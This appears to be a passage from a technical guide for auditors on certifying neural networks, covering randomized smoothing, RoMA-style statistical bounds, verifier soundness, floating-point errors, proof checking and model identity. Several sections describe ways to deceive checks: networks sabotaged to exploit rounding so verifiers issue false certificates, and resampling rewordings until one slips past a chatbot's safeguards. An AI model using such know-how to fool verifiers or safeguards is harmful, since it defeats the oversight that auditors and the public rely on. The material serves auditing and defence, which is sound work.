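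The certificate is statistical only because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues classify 100,000 noisy copies of the image, calculate a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use that limit in the formula. If f labels 99,000 of the copies "pedestrian", the limit is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.1. If the limit is not above 1/2, the procedure abstains. The 0.1% risk of error applies to each image separately, so 10,000 certified images could include ten false certificates on average.

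The certified radius is limited even when all n copies get the same label. The lower limit on p_A is then 0.001^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound with 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies, this gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies of a single image.

Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on a sample of 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right and certified on 49% of the images, and right on 67% when no certificate was required. At a radius of 3, the certified share fell to 12%. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

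The certificate applies to g, so a developer who certifies g and then ships f has no certificate for the product. To be covered, the product has to run the vote on every image it receives. With 100 noisy copies, a vote took 0.15 seconds, and g abstained on 12% of images. In a car's braking system, somebody would have to decide what happens when g abstains.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example in which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 even though an input only 0.8 away changes the decision. It also shows how someone could exploit rounding to obtain false certificates for image classifiers. The paper's corrected procedure runs at nearly the same speed for ordinary digital images and gave very similar certificates for the classifiers tested.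 Rounding is probably a small problem with an honest developer, and an auditor can ask for the corrected version.

A smoothing certificate applies to one input and its neighbours, like the robustness proofs for single images. According to *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), there is still little research on certified robustness across a whole distribution of inputs.

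### RoMA and failures too rare to count

Smoothing establishes that no change within the radius alters the decision. *RoMA* (Robustness Measurement and Assessment; Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates the share of random changes that would alter it. The estimate covers accidental changes, such as those caused by a scratched lens or a disturbed signal, but not malicious ones. Failures are so rare that counting them directly would take too many samples, so RoMA measures how close each sample comes to failing and extrapolates.

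1. The program makes random variants of one image, typically 1,000, in which no pixel changes by more than ε.
2. It runs the network on each variant and records the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson-Darling test, which pays special attention to extreme values. If they don't, it applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x by (x^λ − 1)/λ, or by ln x if λ = 0, with λ chosen to bring the scores closer to a normal curve. If the scores fail the test again, the program stops without a result.
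4. It computes how many standard deviations lie between the average score and a threshold t, and reads the probability of exceeding t from the normal curve.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the scores average 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so around 96% of variants stay below it and about 4% make the network confidently wrong. Wrong answers below the threshold don't count as failures, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. If a product has no such warning, the method misses some of the product's errors.

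Without the transformation, the scores followed a normal distribution for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images. With it, the program produced a result for 82% of the queries in one experiment and 90% in another. The network misclassified 2.9% of variants of cat images with high confidence, but only 0.6% of variants of truck images. Because the rate differed by category, an authority could reasonably set separate limits for a stop sign and a parking sign.

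The Anderson-Darling test does not guarantee soundness, although Levy and Katz say it does. Passing the test with 1,000 samples means only that it found no departure from the normal curve, and it has the least data in the extreme tail. Suppose 1 in 10,000 variants makes the network confidently wrong, while the other scores follow a normal curve whose average lies six standard deviations below the threshold. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad variants. If it contains none, RoMA would report a failure probability of about one in a billion, which is 100,000 times too low.

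### From one image to a category

RoMA gives a score for one image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends it to a whole category. For aeroplanes, for example, it draws 100 images, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. Aeroplanes had the highest average, 99.91%, and cats and ships had the lowest, 99.52%.

To bound the error of such an average, they use Hoeffding's inequality. If each of n independent scores must lie in a range of width w, then

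P(measured average exceeds the true one by e or more) ≤ exp(−2ne² / w²)

A robustness score lies between 0 and 1, so w is 1. With 100 images and a margin of 5 percentage points, the right-hand side is 0.61, too high to be a useful guarantee. Lowering it to 5% would take 600 images. Instead, they set the range at five standard deviations on either side, calculated from the observed scores, and obtain error probabilities below 0.16% for every category. But Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that no score can exceed, and the spread of 100 observed scores doesn't provide them. They justify this range with the normal distribution, so the error bound depends on the same kind of assumption as the scores.

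Even if the bound holds, a margin of 5 points around 99.91% means the true score could be as low as 94.9%. The score also excludes the 6.3% of test images that the network got wrong before anyone disturbed them, so it does not estimate how often the network would be wrong in use.

### Checking RoMA against exact answers

For very small networks, a program called Exact Count can calculate exactly what share of inputs violates a property by dividing up the input space. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) ran it alongside RoMA on seven small synthetic networks and five from the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

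Exact Count finished on six of the synthetic networks, where its results were within one percentage point of RoMA's. It did not finish on any ACAS Xu network within 24 hours. RoMA returned scores between 97.2% and 99.2% for those networks in under 16 minutes each, but there was no exact answer to compare them with. Verifiers now settle ACAS Xu properties in seconds, but they don't provide that answer because they report only whether any violation exists, not how common violations are.

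In the six networks that allowed a comparison, between 11% and 95% of inputs violated the property. The comparison shows that RoMA can estimate common failures fairly well. It provides little evidence about rare ones, because an error of one percentage point is ten million times a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

Levy and colleagues also tried RoMA on two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which they used to classify sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after the transformation. They could still check RoMA's estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% by trying every possible single-letter error, which gave true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The close match is encouraging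 for averages of that size, but the method's formal guarantee doesn't apply to these estimates.

### Levy and Perl's two stages

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Natan Levy, who co-wrote all three RoMA papers, and Gadi Perl turned the method into a proposal for regulators. They argue that AI laws require developers to keep risk acceptable but don't define acceptable risk or specify how to measure it. They propose dividing the work into two stages.

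In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the input domain, ε, meaning the variations in phrasing, format or sensor noise under which the system must keep working. Levy and Perl compare the choice of δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates in return for mobility. Engineering cannot determine δ, and the authority has to publish it before anyone tests the system.

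In the second stage, the developer runs RoMA and gRoMA and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than δ. Since the tools need no access to the network's weights, an outside body can repeat the test and confirm or refute the certificate. The developer has to test again after any material change to the system or its domain.

This separation is the best part of the proposal. A developer who chooses the acceptable failure rate after seeing the results can always pass. Publishing δ beforehand prevents this and gives people affected by the system a number to dispute.

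The original RoMA paper uses δ for the confidence threshold (called t above), with values such as 0.6. Levy and Perl use δ for both that threshold and the acceptable failure probability, which has values such as 10⁻⁹. A certificate that uses δ without defining it is therefore ambiguous.

### Is the bound definitive?

Levy and Perl promise a "definitive, auditable upper bound on the system's true failure rate", but the threats to validity they list show that the bound isn't definitive. They accept that the mathematics breaks down if the scores don't follow a normal distribution, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region, so that an unsafe system is certified. They also accept that there is a small probability that the true rate exceeds the limit, and that the certificate doesn't apply outside the chosen domain.

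The number of samples is a further problem. Levy and Perl take δ = 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence as their example and say that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. For scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 10⁻⁹, it is

n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many images because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. The zero-failure bound needs 4.6 billion trials without a failure for the same target, which is still far more than most testers could run if each trial needs a new image from the road. Levy and Perl's worked example, an automatic emergency brake, has the same target, and they report no measured results for it.

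They also cite the comparison with Exact Count as confirmation that RoMA is accurate enough for critical uses. The comparison contained no rare failures, and it did not cover the ACAS Xu networks, although they describe it as though it did.

When the normality test fails, Levy and Perl suggest either an exhaustive count, which is rarely feasible, or a narrower domain in which the scores pass the test. For a language model, they suggest moving from typing errors to substituted words. The resulting certificate might be valid, but it would not cover the typing errors that users still make. The authority would then choose what to certify based on the properties of the tool, although that choice was meant to be made in the first stage, based on the danger.

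However, the first stage does not depend on RoMA. If an authority set δ at 1 in 1,000, a tester could draw 4,603 fresh inputs from the agreed domain. If none failed, the tester could conclude with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below δ, without assuming a normal distribution. The two-stage design is therefore usable today for modest failure rates, but the evidence doesn't support its use for a rate of 10⁻⁹.

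### The samples must resemble deployment

All these calculations assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 1 image in 10,000 by day and 1 in 50 at dusk. If dusk makes up 1% of the test images, the detector fails on about 0.3 images in 1,000 and could well pass a test that requires a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If dusk makes up 20% of the images in actual driving, it fails on about 4 in 1,000. Further testing on the same mixture would give a more precise estimate of the first rate, but would not show that the rate in use is higher.

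Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, made this point the centre of their criticism of the draft EU AI Act. They wrote that the draft demanded a huge volume of documentation but defined no testable level of quality. In their view, every conformity assessment should have a statistical test at its core, with three elements:

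- a description of the application domain precise enough for an independent person to draw random samples from it
- minimum performance requirements that follow from an analysis of the risks
- a test on independent random samples, drawn after the developer has finished training the model

Nessler and colleagues admit that nobody can write down a formula for all the situations a real product will meet, so they ask for a description in words of how to collect one sample at a time, including details such as the camera's resolution or the region where the product will be used. They also reject a fixed official test set because, once companies must pass it to sell a product, information about it will leak into training and the results will no longer predict performance on new inputs. An assessor therefore has to collect fresh samples for each assessment. This is expensive, but Nessler and colleagues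 consider much of the effort unavoidable.

Doms worked for TÜV Austria, a certification company that already sold a certificate based on these principles. He therefore had a commercial interest in the recommendation, though the statistical argument doesn't depend on that interest. Nessler and colleagues intend their procedure mainly for systems that stay fixed after the assessment. They say no test can establish in advance how a system that keeps optimising itself will behave.

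The gap they described remained in 2026. Levy and Perl made much the same complaint about the adopted Act, which they say specifies neither an acceptable failure rate nor a way to measure one. The Act's first European standard covers providers' quality controls.

### Random failures are not attacks

A random test measures how often failures occur when nobody is looking for them. An attacker who can search systematically may easily find a failure that affects only one input in a billion. Nessler and colleagues therefore hold that random sampling cannot measure the risk of deliberate attacks, and Levy and Perl likewise exclude attacks from their certificate.

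An unskilled attacker can exploit even a low failure rate by trying many times. If 1 in 1,000 random rewordings of a forbidden request gets past a chatbot's safeguards, a program that tries 2,995 of them has a 95% chance of at least one success. The zero-failure test uses the same calculation. A failure rate that is tolerable for accidents may therefore be far too high when attempts are automated.

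Randomised smoothing covers attacks, since its certificate applies to every change to the input within a given radius, including the worst one. But it covers only small numerical changes, and someone who rewrites a request to a chatbot isn't limited to those.

Ordinary use of a chatbot is also hard to separate from attack. Nessler and colleagues point out that users who dislike an answer rephrase the question until they get what they want, which amounts to a search through the model's possible outputs. They consider it feasible to test the answers to typical first prompts, or to test whether a chatbot produces unethical content that the user didn't ask for. A regulator could use a certificate limited to such cases to judge how the chatbot responds to people who use it in good faith, but not to bound what a determined user could extract from it.

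## What must an auditor ask about a certificate?

An auditor usually receives a certificate along with the developer's account of what it shows. That account can be wrong even if the proof or statistics are correct, because the certificate may cover different inputs, an older version of the model, or a property that nobody needs. An auditor can find most of these errors by asking eight questions, which apply to both formal and statistical certificates.

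### 1. What exactly is the property?

A developer can state a robustness property in one sentence, but most verifiers take it in a language called VNN-LIB, and take the network in a format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). VNN-LIB cannot treat an image as a single object, so that sentence becomes a file of a couple of thousand lines, by Cordeiro and colleagues' count. Neither format has a formally defined meaning. The ONNX documentation explains convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in a single sentence without a mathematical definition.

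*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the file also defines a counterexample to the property, not the property itself. The verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits this definition. For robustness, the file has to cover every incorrect label that the network could give an image within the permitted distance. If one label is missing, the verifier can answer "proved" for a network that wrongly gives that label. If a typing error puts a lower limit above the upper one, no input fits and every network passes.

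An auditor should therefore ask for the property in words, in mathematical notation and as the file the verifier reads, and for the name of someone other than the author who compared the three. Another easy test is to run the verifier on the same file with a network that plainly violates the property. If the result is "proved", there is an error. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let engineers write a property in a form close to ordinary mathematics and translate it automatically. The auditor then has much less to read but must also trust the translator.

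### 2. Which inputs does it cover, and what share of real operation is that?

An auditor can answer the first half of this question from the specification, but can answer the second only with data. Verified robust accuracy is a useful measure for a test set. It is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier also certifies as robust. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports it for 500,000 particle-physics events. The certifier certified 76.8% of them, but only 59.1% were both certified and correctly classified. For the other 17.6%, the certificate establishes that a wrong answer stays the same under small changes to the input. The auditor has to ask for verified robust accuracy because a developer could truthfully quote the share of certified inputs instead.

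A test set only approximates real use, but some certifiers are fast enough to run alongside the product. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, a 2025 paper, describes one that does the slow part of the calculation once and then checks each output as the network produces it. A developer could log the share of outputs certified each day and give the auditor the log. For proofs about fixed regions, the log would record the share of real inputs that fall inside a region. With small regions around stored photographs, that share is probably close to zero, because a camera rarely takes almost the same picture twice.

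The certified set can also contain inputs that never occur. Suppose a system encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Cordeiro and colleagues note that engineers usually run the verifier on every number from 0 to 1, because treating the two values as separate cases is much slower. A proof for the whole range still holds for 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 does not reveal a fault in the real system. The auditor should check whether a counterexample's input can occur before concluding that a property fails.

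### 3. What does it assume about sensors, users and the environment, and who checked?

Cordeiro and colleagues divide a proof about a whole system into three steps, which an auditor can use as a checklist:

- The network has a certain property, stated in terms of the numbers it receives and returns.
- The network together with the software around it, which turns sensor readings into those numbers and the results into actions, has a corresponding property in terms of real objects.
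- The whole system is safe if this component behaves as the second step says.

A neural-network verifier normally supplies only the first step. Suppose a collision-avoidance network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching from less than 2,000 metres away, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 50 metres. An aircraft at 1,999 metres may then appear to be at 2,049, so the proof has to cover measured distances up to 2,050 metres. Somebody also has to test the sensor, in rain as well as in clear air, to establish the 50-metre figure.

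The effects can be large. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment in which accuracy differed by 6% once the experimenters considered the whole image pipeline, including camera noise and image processing. Assumptions about people are harder to test. Borg and colleagues tolerated some missed pedestrians in SMIRK partly because the driver can still brake. Checking whether drivers still do so after months of relying on the system requires observing them on the road. An auditor should expect a list of the assumptions, with the evidence for each one, the person who checked it, and a way to notice during operation that it no longer holds.

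### 4. Is it a proof or an estimate, and with what confidence?

A tool's name does not show whether a result is a proof or a probabilistic guarantee. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, produces proofs for many problems, but its developers have added a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique. According to Kaulen and colleagues' report, this method works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. An auditor who sees "verified with NNV" therefore has to ask which method produced each result.

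For an estimate, the auditor also needs the sample size, any assumption about the shape of the distribution, and what the confidence refers to. If a developer bounds the failure rates of ten components separately, each with 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten bounds hold may be as low as 50%. It is about 60% if the tests are independent. Combining the ten bounds in a rigorous proof does not raise this confidence.

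### 5. Is the verifier sound?

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Verifiers are complicated programs optimised for speed, and they contain bugs. The annual contest catches only some of these bugs, because the organisers generally don't know the right answers. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept "violated" if the tool reporting it gives a valid counterexample. If nobody finds a counterexample, a false "proved" earns full points.

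In 2023, Marabou, a widely used verifier, reported proofs for every problem in a group involving vision transformers, and no other tool could refute them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of issues with an external program that Marabou used. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) use this case in *SoundnessBench* to explain why they built a test whose answers they know in advance.

Zhou and colleagues hid 206 counterexamples by training 26 networks with two opposing aims. Each network had to misclassify certain chosen inputs close to ordinary examples and resist the standard searches for counterexamples everywhere else. The second aim matters because many verifiers begin with such a search, and an easy counterexample would end the run before the proof method started. They also included problems without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume that "proved"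 is always wrong.

The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The first two took first and second place in the 2025 contest. Huan Zhang, who co-wrote the paper, also co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, which makes the result more credible because he had no incentive to find fault with that tool. A single false "proved" on this test shows conclusively that the verifier has a bug. A clean result is much weaker evidence that it has none, since a bug may show up only with other networks or properties. An auditor can still ask for a clean result, along with the verifier's version number and the result from a second verifier that shares little code with the first.

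### Rounding and the order of additions

Even a verifier without bugs can prove something about the wrong object. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, whereas the product computes with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format, called single precision, keeps 24 binary digits. Above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can represent only every second whole number, so the order of a calculation can change the result:

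(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) = 1

In the first line, the computer can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, so it rounds to 2²⁴ and the 1 is lost. Exact arithmetic gives 1 both times. Every layer of a neural network computes long sums like this, and the software chooses the order of the additions for speed. On a graphics card, that order can vary from one run to the next.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs on a particular machine. Making the verifier more precise doesn't establish practical soundness, because the proof would still be about the network in exact arithmetic. To show that the difference matters, they hid small components in networks that recognise handwritten digits. These components react to the precision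 or order of the arithmetic and make the networks give wrong answers on some machines. One network classified 98% of test images correctly when a graphics card processed ten images at a time, but 0.1% when it processed them one by one.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight well-known verifiers on the sabotaged networks. All eight caught the easiest manipulation, but they all missed one that depended on numerical precision and the hardest to detect of those that depended on order. Missing the order-based manipulation is less troubling, because it never took effect in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried. The precision-based one made the network go wrong in an environment that a customer might well use.

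These attacks require someone who controls the weights and wants to deceive the verifier. That is a realistic concern when a company buys a model from a supplier it doesn't know well, or when the developer profits from the certificate. Murray examined whether rounding also matters for a network that wasn't built to deceive.

### Certificates for the arithmetic that actually runs

Murray studied the formally verified certifier from question 2. Its authors used Dafny, a tool that checks programs against their specifications, to prove that the program is correct. The certifier looks at the margin m, the lead of the winning label's score over another label's score. It also computes a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much this margin can change per unit of change in the input. The label is safe from every change of size ε or less if, for each other label,

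m > L × ε

With a margin of 2, a constant of 4 and changes of up to 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.2 (4 × 0.3), so the label stays the same. The constant usually overstates the network's sensitivity, and an auditor might hope that the overestimate makes up for rounding errors.

The certifier is a verified program, but its proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can make a certificate false even when the program has made no mistake. For honestly trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary test images found none at the usual sizes of change. Murray then altered a digit network so that very large numbers enter the calculation and cancel out near the end, which amplifies the rounding errors about a million times. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and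 the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same alteration produced at least 370 false certificates for a network that classifies small colour photographs.

Murray's own certifier adds a term E, which limits the total rounding error both for the image itself and for every input within ε of it:

m > L × ε + E

On the altered networks, E is so large that the certifier correctly certifies nothing. On unaltered networks, the certified share of digit images fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%, but the certified share of colour photographs fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Using measurements from a more precise run of the same network raised the share for photographs to 33.0%. Each check takes a few thousandths of a second. However, the method certifies no input at all with 16-bit numbers, and many specialised AI chips use 16 or even 8 bits.

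Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is a separate, unverified Python program. Murray also discloses using generative AI to help develop both. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checks them. An auditor who relies on the Python program has only Murray's own checks and a comparison with the earlier certifier's results as evidence that it is correct.

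Another approach is to verify the network's code, including its arithmetic, with general tools for finding errors in software. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code whose correct verdicts they knew. One piece computes x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never falls as x rises. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the examples and a wrong one for 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools improved after Manino and colleagues released an earlier version of the test, but an auditor cannot yet rely on them for whole networks.

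An auditor should therefore ask whether the guarantee covers rounding errors, and for which number format and order of operations. If it covers only exact arithmetic, the developer can at least report the smallest margin by which a certificate passed and the largest rounding error seen in tests. If the margin is thousands of times larger than the error, rounding is unlikely to overturn the result in a network from an honest developer.

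### Proofs that a small program can check

With a proof checker, an auditor can deal with bugs in the verifier without examining the verifier. The developer has the verifier write down its proof, the checker confirms it, and the auditor then has to trust only the checker. A counterexample is enough to confirm "violated", but "proved" needs more, as the small network from the discussion of formal proofs shows:

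y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

To prove that y is at most 1.5, the verifier assumes that y is at least 1.5 and derives a contradiction. If x is 0 or more, the network outputs y = x, which gives three facts:

- y − x ≤ 0
- x ≤ 1
- −y ≤ −1.5

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. The case with negative x works the same way. Here every multiplier is 1, but in general the verifier has to multiply the facts by suitable numbers before adding them. The proof consists of a tree of cases and a list of multipliers for each final case. A verifier may need hours to find the tree and the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

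*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof production to Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that Marabou's proofs for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks contained over 1.46 million final cases. Marabou's checker confirmed more than 99.99% of them, and a separate trusted solver confirmed the rest. This is impressive for networks of 300 neurons, but Marabou's checker uses floating-point arithmetic and can make rounding errors.

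A second checker removes this weakness by calculating with exact numbers, which makes it slower. It is written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that statements about the checker can also be proved. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) reports proofs that the checker is consistent with the underlying theorems of linear algebra, but the whole checker had not yet been proved correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) uses such theorems to certify the contradictions at the ends of the tree.

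Several obstacles keep proof checking from becoming routine:

- **Size.** The tree grows with every split into cases, and the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) works on making the proofs smaller.
- **Coverage.** Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording, and the 2022 proofs leave this step out. An error there would go unnoticed.
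- **Variety.** Verifiers build different kinds of evidence. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), some divide the inputs into regions and bound the output in each, while others show that no combination of active and inactive neurons allows a violation. A checker for one kind cannot read another. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a shared format of exact fractions that would not depend on the verifier.

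In Cordeiro and colleagues' comparison of tools, Marabou produces proofs and α,β-CROWN doesn't. α,β-CROWN settles the most problems, but it gives an outsider no proof to check when its answer is positive. For a high-stakes claim about a small network, an auditor could reasonably insist on a verifier that produces proofs, even if it is slower. Even a checked proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so the auditor has to ask about rounding separately.

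### 6. Is the certified model the deployed one?

A developer can identify a model file with a cryptographic hash, a short number that a standard procedure computes from the whole file. Changing even the last digit of one weight changes the hash completely, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. The certificate should state the hash of the certified file. The auditor then computes the hash of the file in the product and compares the two.

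However, the verifier usually works on an ONNX copy of the network, while the product often runs the original or a compiled version. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the conversion to ONNX remains largely manual and unverified. Several other things can change the behaviour of a network without changing its stored weights:

- **Compilers and libraries.** They merge layers and choose among several methods for the same operation. Researchers have seen graphics cards switch between such methods unpredictably.
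- **Number precision.** A product may convert the weights to 8-bit integers when it loads them. Integers avoid the problem with the order of additions, but the converted network is a different one and needs a verifier designed for integers.
- **Pre-processing.** If the software crops or rescales camera images in a new way, every input to the network changes.

The auditor therefore needs hashes for the pre-processing code, the converted network and the compiled program, and a record of the hardware and settings. It is also worth asking the developer to run the certified copy and the finished product on several thousand identical inputs and report the largest difference between their outputs. This should catch most conversion mistakes, but it will not expose sabotage that takes effect only on other machines.

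Hardware attestation can provide evidence when the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor computes hashes of what it loads there and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built in. An evaluation run there can produce a signed statement that a test program with one hash examined a model with another hash and obtained a certain score. The weights can stay hidden from the auditor, and the test questions from the developer. Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a result came from a particular hidden model, without relying on a chip manufacturer, but they require far more computation than running the model does.

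Neither technique shows that the test was good, and a signed score for one model is no evidence that customers receive that model. To show that they do, the service would have to supply attestations while it runs, and someone would have to check them. Hardware attestation also depends on the manufacturer's honesty and the chip's security, and researchers have broken such protections before.

### 7. Which changes void the certificate?

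A formal proof about a network holds only for the exact weights the verifier examined. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) usually changes many weights slightly and voids the proof, even if the average accuracy stays the same. Repeating the original training does not restore the proof. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which repeating the same training run on other platforms changed the accuracy by 2.9%. Changing the pre-processing, number format or compiler can also void a certificate. If the operating domain changes, a formal proof remains true but may no longer cover the relevant inputs, while a statistical bound no longer applies.

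A developer can sometimes carry a proof over to a new version by proving that the old and new networks behave almost identically. Suppose that throughout the certified set, the old network's top label leads by at least 0.5, and each score differs by at most 0.2 between the two networks. The lead can shrink by at most 0.4, so the new network gives the same labels with a lead of at least 0.1. Verifiers for such comparisons exist, but Murray notes that they assume exact arithmetic for both networks. VNN-LIB can also refer to only one network at a time.

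Certification is easier to repeat if it is fast. Murray's certifier takes between a few seconds and about three minutes to prepare for each new network, so a developer could run it after every update. A proof that takes days is more likely to lapse. The certificate should therefore list the changes that invalidate it, so that the auditor can compare the list with the developer's record of updates.

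### 8. How many attempts failed, timed out or went unreported?

An auditor must ask how many images the developer tried to certify, as well as how many were certified. In Murray's tests on 10,000 colour photographs, the certifier proved robustness for 4,612 of them (46.1%) in exact arithmetic. Attacks showed that at least 33.4% were not robust, and about 20.5% remained undecided. A developer who published only the number certified would leave out the most important fact, that a third of the images are known to lack the property.

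Verification contests encourage researchers to attempt as many problems as possible, since a timeout or an "unknown" loses no points. This is reasonable in a contest because the organisers publish every result. Participating teams can also vote on which problems belong in the main part, and NNV's developers adapt their method to each group of problems. A company that certifies its own product can choose problems and settings just as freely, but no organiser publishes its failures.

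An auditor should ask for a log of every property, model version, verifier setting, time limit and answer. The developer can make the log more credible by sending the auditor the specification, the model's hash and the time limit before the run begins, so that any missing result is noticeable. The auditor still can't detect runs that the developer carried out privately before then. For a statistical test, the auditor can also insist on the fresh samples that Nessler and colleagues call for.

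### A published braking certificate under the eight questions

Levy and Perl apply their two-stage proposal to the camera network of an automatic emergency brake. They conclude that the procedure produces "a concrete, auditable certificate", but they publish only a template for one. They don't name a network or give a sample size, and they say only that the model receives its certificate if its failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹.

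| Question | What Levy and Perl supply | What an auditor would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Property | Disturbances must not make the network misclassify a pedestrian | The confidence threshold; a limit on needless braking |
| 2. Inputs | Glare, lens scratches and sensor noise | The size of each disturbance and how often it occurs |
| 3. Assumptions | Failures are accidental; a monitor detects conditions outside the domain | Evidence that simulated glare and scratches resemble real ones; tests of the monitor |
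| 4. Proof or estimate | An estimate, with 99% confidence as an example | The number of samples and a result |
| 5. Soundness | An acknowledgement that industry has not yet tried the tools at length | Tests of the tools on rare failures with a known rate |
| 6. Model identity | Nothing | A named network, its hash and the hardware |
| 7. Changes | New certification after a material update or a change of domain | A definition of "material" |
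| 8. Attempts | Nothing | The number of versions and tests, including failed ones |

Levy and Perl come closest to fully answering question 7. Their method also has an advantage on questions 5 and 6. Because it only requires running the network and observing the outputs, a tester can apply it to the finished product on its real hardware. The results then include the effects of rounding, compilers and pre-processing, which most formal proofs leave out. Levy and Perl don't require testing the finished product, but an auditor could.

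The treatment of real operation in question 2 is sensible in outline. Levy and Perl divide the permitted failure rate among the disturbances, weighting each by how often a car meets it:

total failure rate ≈ sum of (exposure × failure rate under that disturbance) ≤ 10⁻⁹

Sensor noise is always present, so its exposure is 1 and its failure rate alone must stay below the limit. For glare and scratches, the paper gives only "high" and "low" instead of numbers, so nobody can calculate the sum. The sum also leaves out fog, a scratched lens in low sun and, as always with gRoMA, every pedestrian the network misses in an undisturbed image.

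The units don't match either. The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to an hour of operation, but RoMA estimates a probability for each disturbed image. A camera that takes ten images a second records 36,000 in an hour. If every misclassified image counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A single misclassified image rarely prevents the car from braking, so the right limit is probably less strict. Somebody still has to derive it from how the braking system combines successive images.

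Question 8 matters more for this proposal than for most. Levy and Perl recommend that developers whose model fails the test retrain it on the weak points and test it again, as part of the normal software cycle. This is good engineering, but each new test gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

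## What must an auditor ask about a monitor?

Levy and Perl's braking certificate applies only while the car stays within the certified conditions, and they rely on a monitor to detect when it doesn't. An auditor who accepts such a certificate therefore relies on the monitor too. The auditor needs to check that someone responds to the monitor's alarms, as well as checking its code, because even perfect detection achieves nothing without a response.

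### Four kinds of monitor

An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when a system's input is unlike the training data. SMIRK's monitor, the network that rebuilds each camera image, is one. Engineers can build such a detector without examples of failures, which helps because the most dangerous inputs are often those nobody thought to collect. But the system may handle an unfamiliar input well, as SMIRK's pedestrian detector did with the construction worker whom the monitor kept rejecting. The system can also fail on an ordinary-looking input without triggering the alarm.

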